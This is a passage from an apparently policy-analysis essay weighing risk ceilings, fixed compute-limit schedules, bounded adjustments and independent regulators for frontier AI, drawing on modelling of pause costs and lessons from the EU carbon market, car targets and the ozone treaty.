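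Customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months. The loss over five years is still only 13 percent because services in the later years are worth much more in the model. A real government would face demands for relief almost immediately, but Gan assumes that the regulator keeps to its rule and that developers obey it.

The main inputs, including the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk and the one-year lead, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan also derived the fitted productivity from these judgments, choosing the value at which a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 percent to the project's figure of 40 percent. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls to 0.50, but the plan reduces five-year services by 43 percent instead of 13. A lower estimate of the catastrophe risk leaves the minimum unchanged, because Gan's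 ceiling falls in proportion.

Legislators who set a ceiling on risk cannot predict how long the resulting delay will be. In one version of the scenario, developers meet the ceiling by slowing down and moving the freed computing power to safety research. The delay is 12 months if that research has the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

Fixed shares of computing power, by contrast, settle the dates but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, the shares Gan tests raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer operating dangerous models before reaching the final one.

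A government that promises both a ceiling and a deadline can't know when it adopts them whether it will have to break one. The law could specify which promise to relax if the government can't keep both. Companies would then at least know what happens if safety research goes badly, and the government could relax that promise without breaking the law.

### The case for fixed dates

A developer that knows the ceiling for 2030 can decide now how many chips to order, and a company that sells safety tools can estimate how many customers it will have. Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, point out that investors favour long-term predictability and hold back without it. They trace the uncertainty to strategic behaviour between governments and companies, new information about damage and costs, and political change. A firm commitment reduces the uncertainty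 from strategic behaviour and political change, but makes it harder for a government to use new information.

Fixed dates also give lobbyists fewer decisions to influence. If a regulator resets a limit every year and resists pressure nine times out of ten, the chance that it resists five years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If a legislature instead adopts the whole schedule in one vote, a company that wants relief has to persuade the legislature to reopen it. This advantage is modest, since the EU changed its 2025 car target in about two months without any scheduled review.

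The European carbon market's fixed schedule stayed in force but stopped having much effect. The EU had settled years in advance how many allowances to issue. Then the financial crisis reduced steel production by 28 percent in one year, and companies needed far fewer allowances than expected. The price fell from 30 euros in January 2008 to below 5 euros in January 2013 (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014, *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy*). Cheap foreign credits and support for renewable energy probably contributed. Forecasters had expected 20 to 39 euros, so a company that had invested in cleaner production on that basis was worse off, even though the EU issued the number of allowances it had promised.

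Grosjean and colleagues asked 23 specialists whether the low price indicated a problem, and the answers split almost evenly among yes, no and cannot say. If the market's only purpose was to meet the cap cheaply, it was working, and changing the rules could have damaged the EU's credibility. But the fixed schedule was failing if the purpose was to get companies to develop cleaner technology.

Better algorithms could make a fixed compute ceiling ineffective in much the same way. A fixed date is therefore most useful where legislators can predict what effect a requirement will have when the date arrives, as with a deadline for installing security equipment.

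### Limits on adjustment

A law can restrict the evidence that may be used to change a limit. It might allow test results, serious incidents and progress in monitoring models, but exclude the industry's costs and the position of competitors. This would come close to the speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where the cap changes only in response to news about the technology. By contrast, the EU's review of its car targets had to consider whether the transition was economically viable.

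A limit that turns out to cost ten times the forecast may no longer be worth keeping, but if the law leaves costs out entirely, the government would have to break the rule to relax the limit. A compromise is to let costs count only when someone who would not benefit from relief confirms them, as the catalyst suppliers did in 1973. The law also has to deal with unclear evidence. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so it could not have shown whether a trigger set at 2 had been met.

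The EU adopted an adjustment of this kind for its carbon market. The Commission proposed a reserve in January 2014, and it began operating in 2019. The reserve was designed to withhold allowances when the surplus exceeded 833 million and to release some when it fell below 400 million. No official had to judge whether the price was too low, and companies could follow the same surplus figures as the Commission. An AI limit would be harder to automate because nobody can count danger the way officials count allowances.

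Legislators can also set bounds on each adjustment. For example, a law could double a compute ceiling every year by default but let the regulator choose any factor between 1.5 and 2.5.

| Years | Lowest permitted ceiling | Normal path | Highest permitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 16 | 39 |

*Ceiling as a multiple of its starting level*

The seemingly narrow yearly bounds compound, so after four years the highest possible ceiling is almost eight times the lowest. At the maximum yearly rate, the ceiling would grow almost as much in three years as it normally would in four. A second bound, on the total departure from the normal path, would prevent so wide a range. For example, the law could require the ceiling to stay between half and twice the normal figure. After four years it would then be between 8 and 32, a range a developer could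 plan for.

Finally, legislators can decide what happens when the regulator makes no decision. If the ceiling rises only after the regulator finds the next level safe enough, delay or deadlock leaves the ceiling where it is. Companies would then want the regulator to have enough staff and good tests, because they could not advance without a decision. But a government that wanted to stop AI development altogether could leave the regulator without staff. The law also needs to state clearly what triggers the default, since the Department of Energy blocked the light bulb default for more than two years by disputing whether it had been triggered.

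### Handing the decision to an independent body

All of these arrangements require someone to interpret the evidence. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) applies the problem of time inconsistency to a carbon tax, which a government is tempted to cut once companies have invested in cleaner equipment. It proposes a remedy from monetary policy, where governments let independent central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to accept inflation in exchange for more jobs before an election.

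Brunner and colleagues list three devices that could make a policy more credible and still leave some room to adjust it: a law that sets out long-term arrangements for governing the policy, arrangements that secure investors' stakes in the emissions market, and an independent carbon agency. In 2013 the German Council of Economic Experts proposed a similar agency, a "certificate central bank" to stabilise carbon prices. Supporters of such bodies expect them to respond to surprises faster than a legislature and to be harder to lobby.

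Grosjean and colleagues list several objections to delegation. It may only move the problem, because a government that can't commit to a carbon price may also be unable to commit to leaving an agency alone. The agency may have the wrong priorities, the industry may capture it, and voters can't hold it to account.

The first objection is only partly right. A government can usually postpone one deadline with little publicity, but dismissing the head of an independent body or taking away its powers is more visible. Delegation therefore raises P, the harm a government suffers by abandoning a stage in the hold-up example, without making it unlimited. How much it raises P depends on how easily the next government can replace the body's members.

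The cases in the earlier sections don't show how well this would work. California's air board and EPA often changed their own dates, and limits that Congress wrote into law tended to last longer. But neither agency had a central bank's independence, and the president can fire EPA's head at will. Under the ozone treaty, independent expert panels reported on the evidence while governments kept the power to change the limits. That worked well for CFCs, but because the panels only gave advice, it doesn't show how well an independent body would make the decisions itself.

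An AI body would be at particular risk of capture by developers. Most of the people who can judge the most capable models work for a handful of developers, have worked for them, or might want to. The body would also depend on those developers for data, unless the law gave it direct access to their models. Central banks have an easier task because the public can see monthly inflation figures, while an AI body that kept the risk low would have no comparable figure to show.

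Legitimacy may be even harder to secure. According to Stiftung Mercator, a foundation that helped set up the climate research institute MCC, Ottmar Edenhofer said as the institute's director that an independent European carbon body with real discretion would require changing the EU's treaties and democratic support at European level. An AI body that could ban the most valuable products of some of the world's largest companies would need at least as much support.

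A legislature could keep more of the responsibility by writing the outer bounds and the default into statute and letting the body decide only within those bounds. The American HFC law divides authority similarly, which let EPA loosen the product rules but not the limit on total HFCs.
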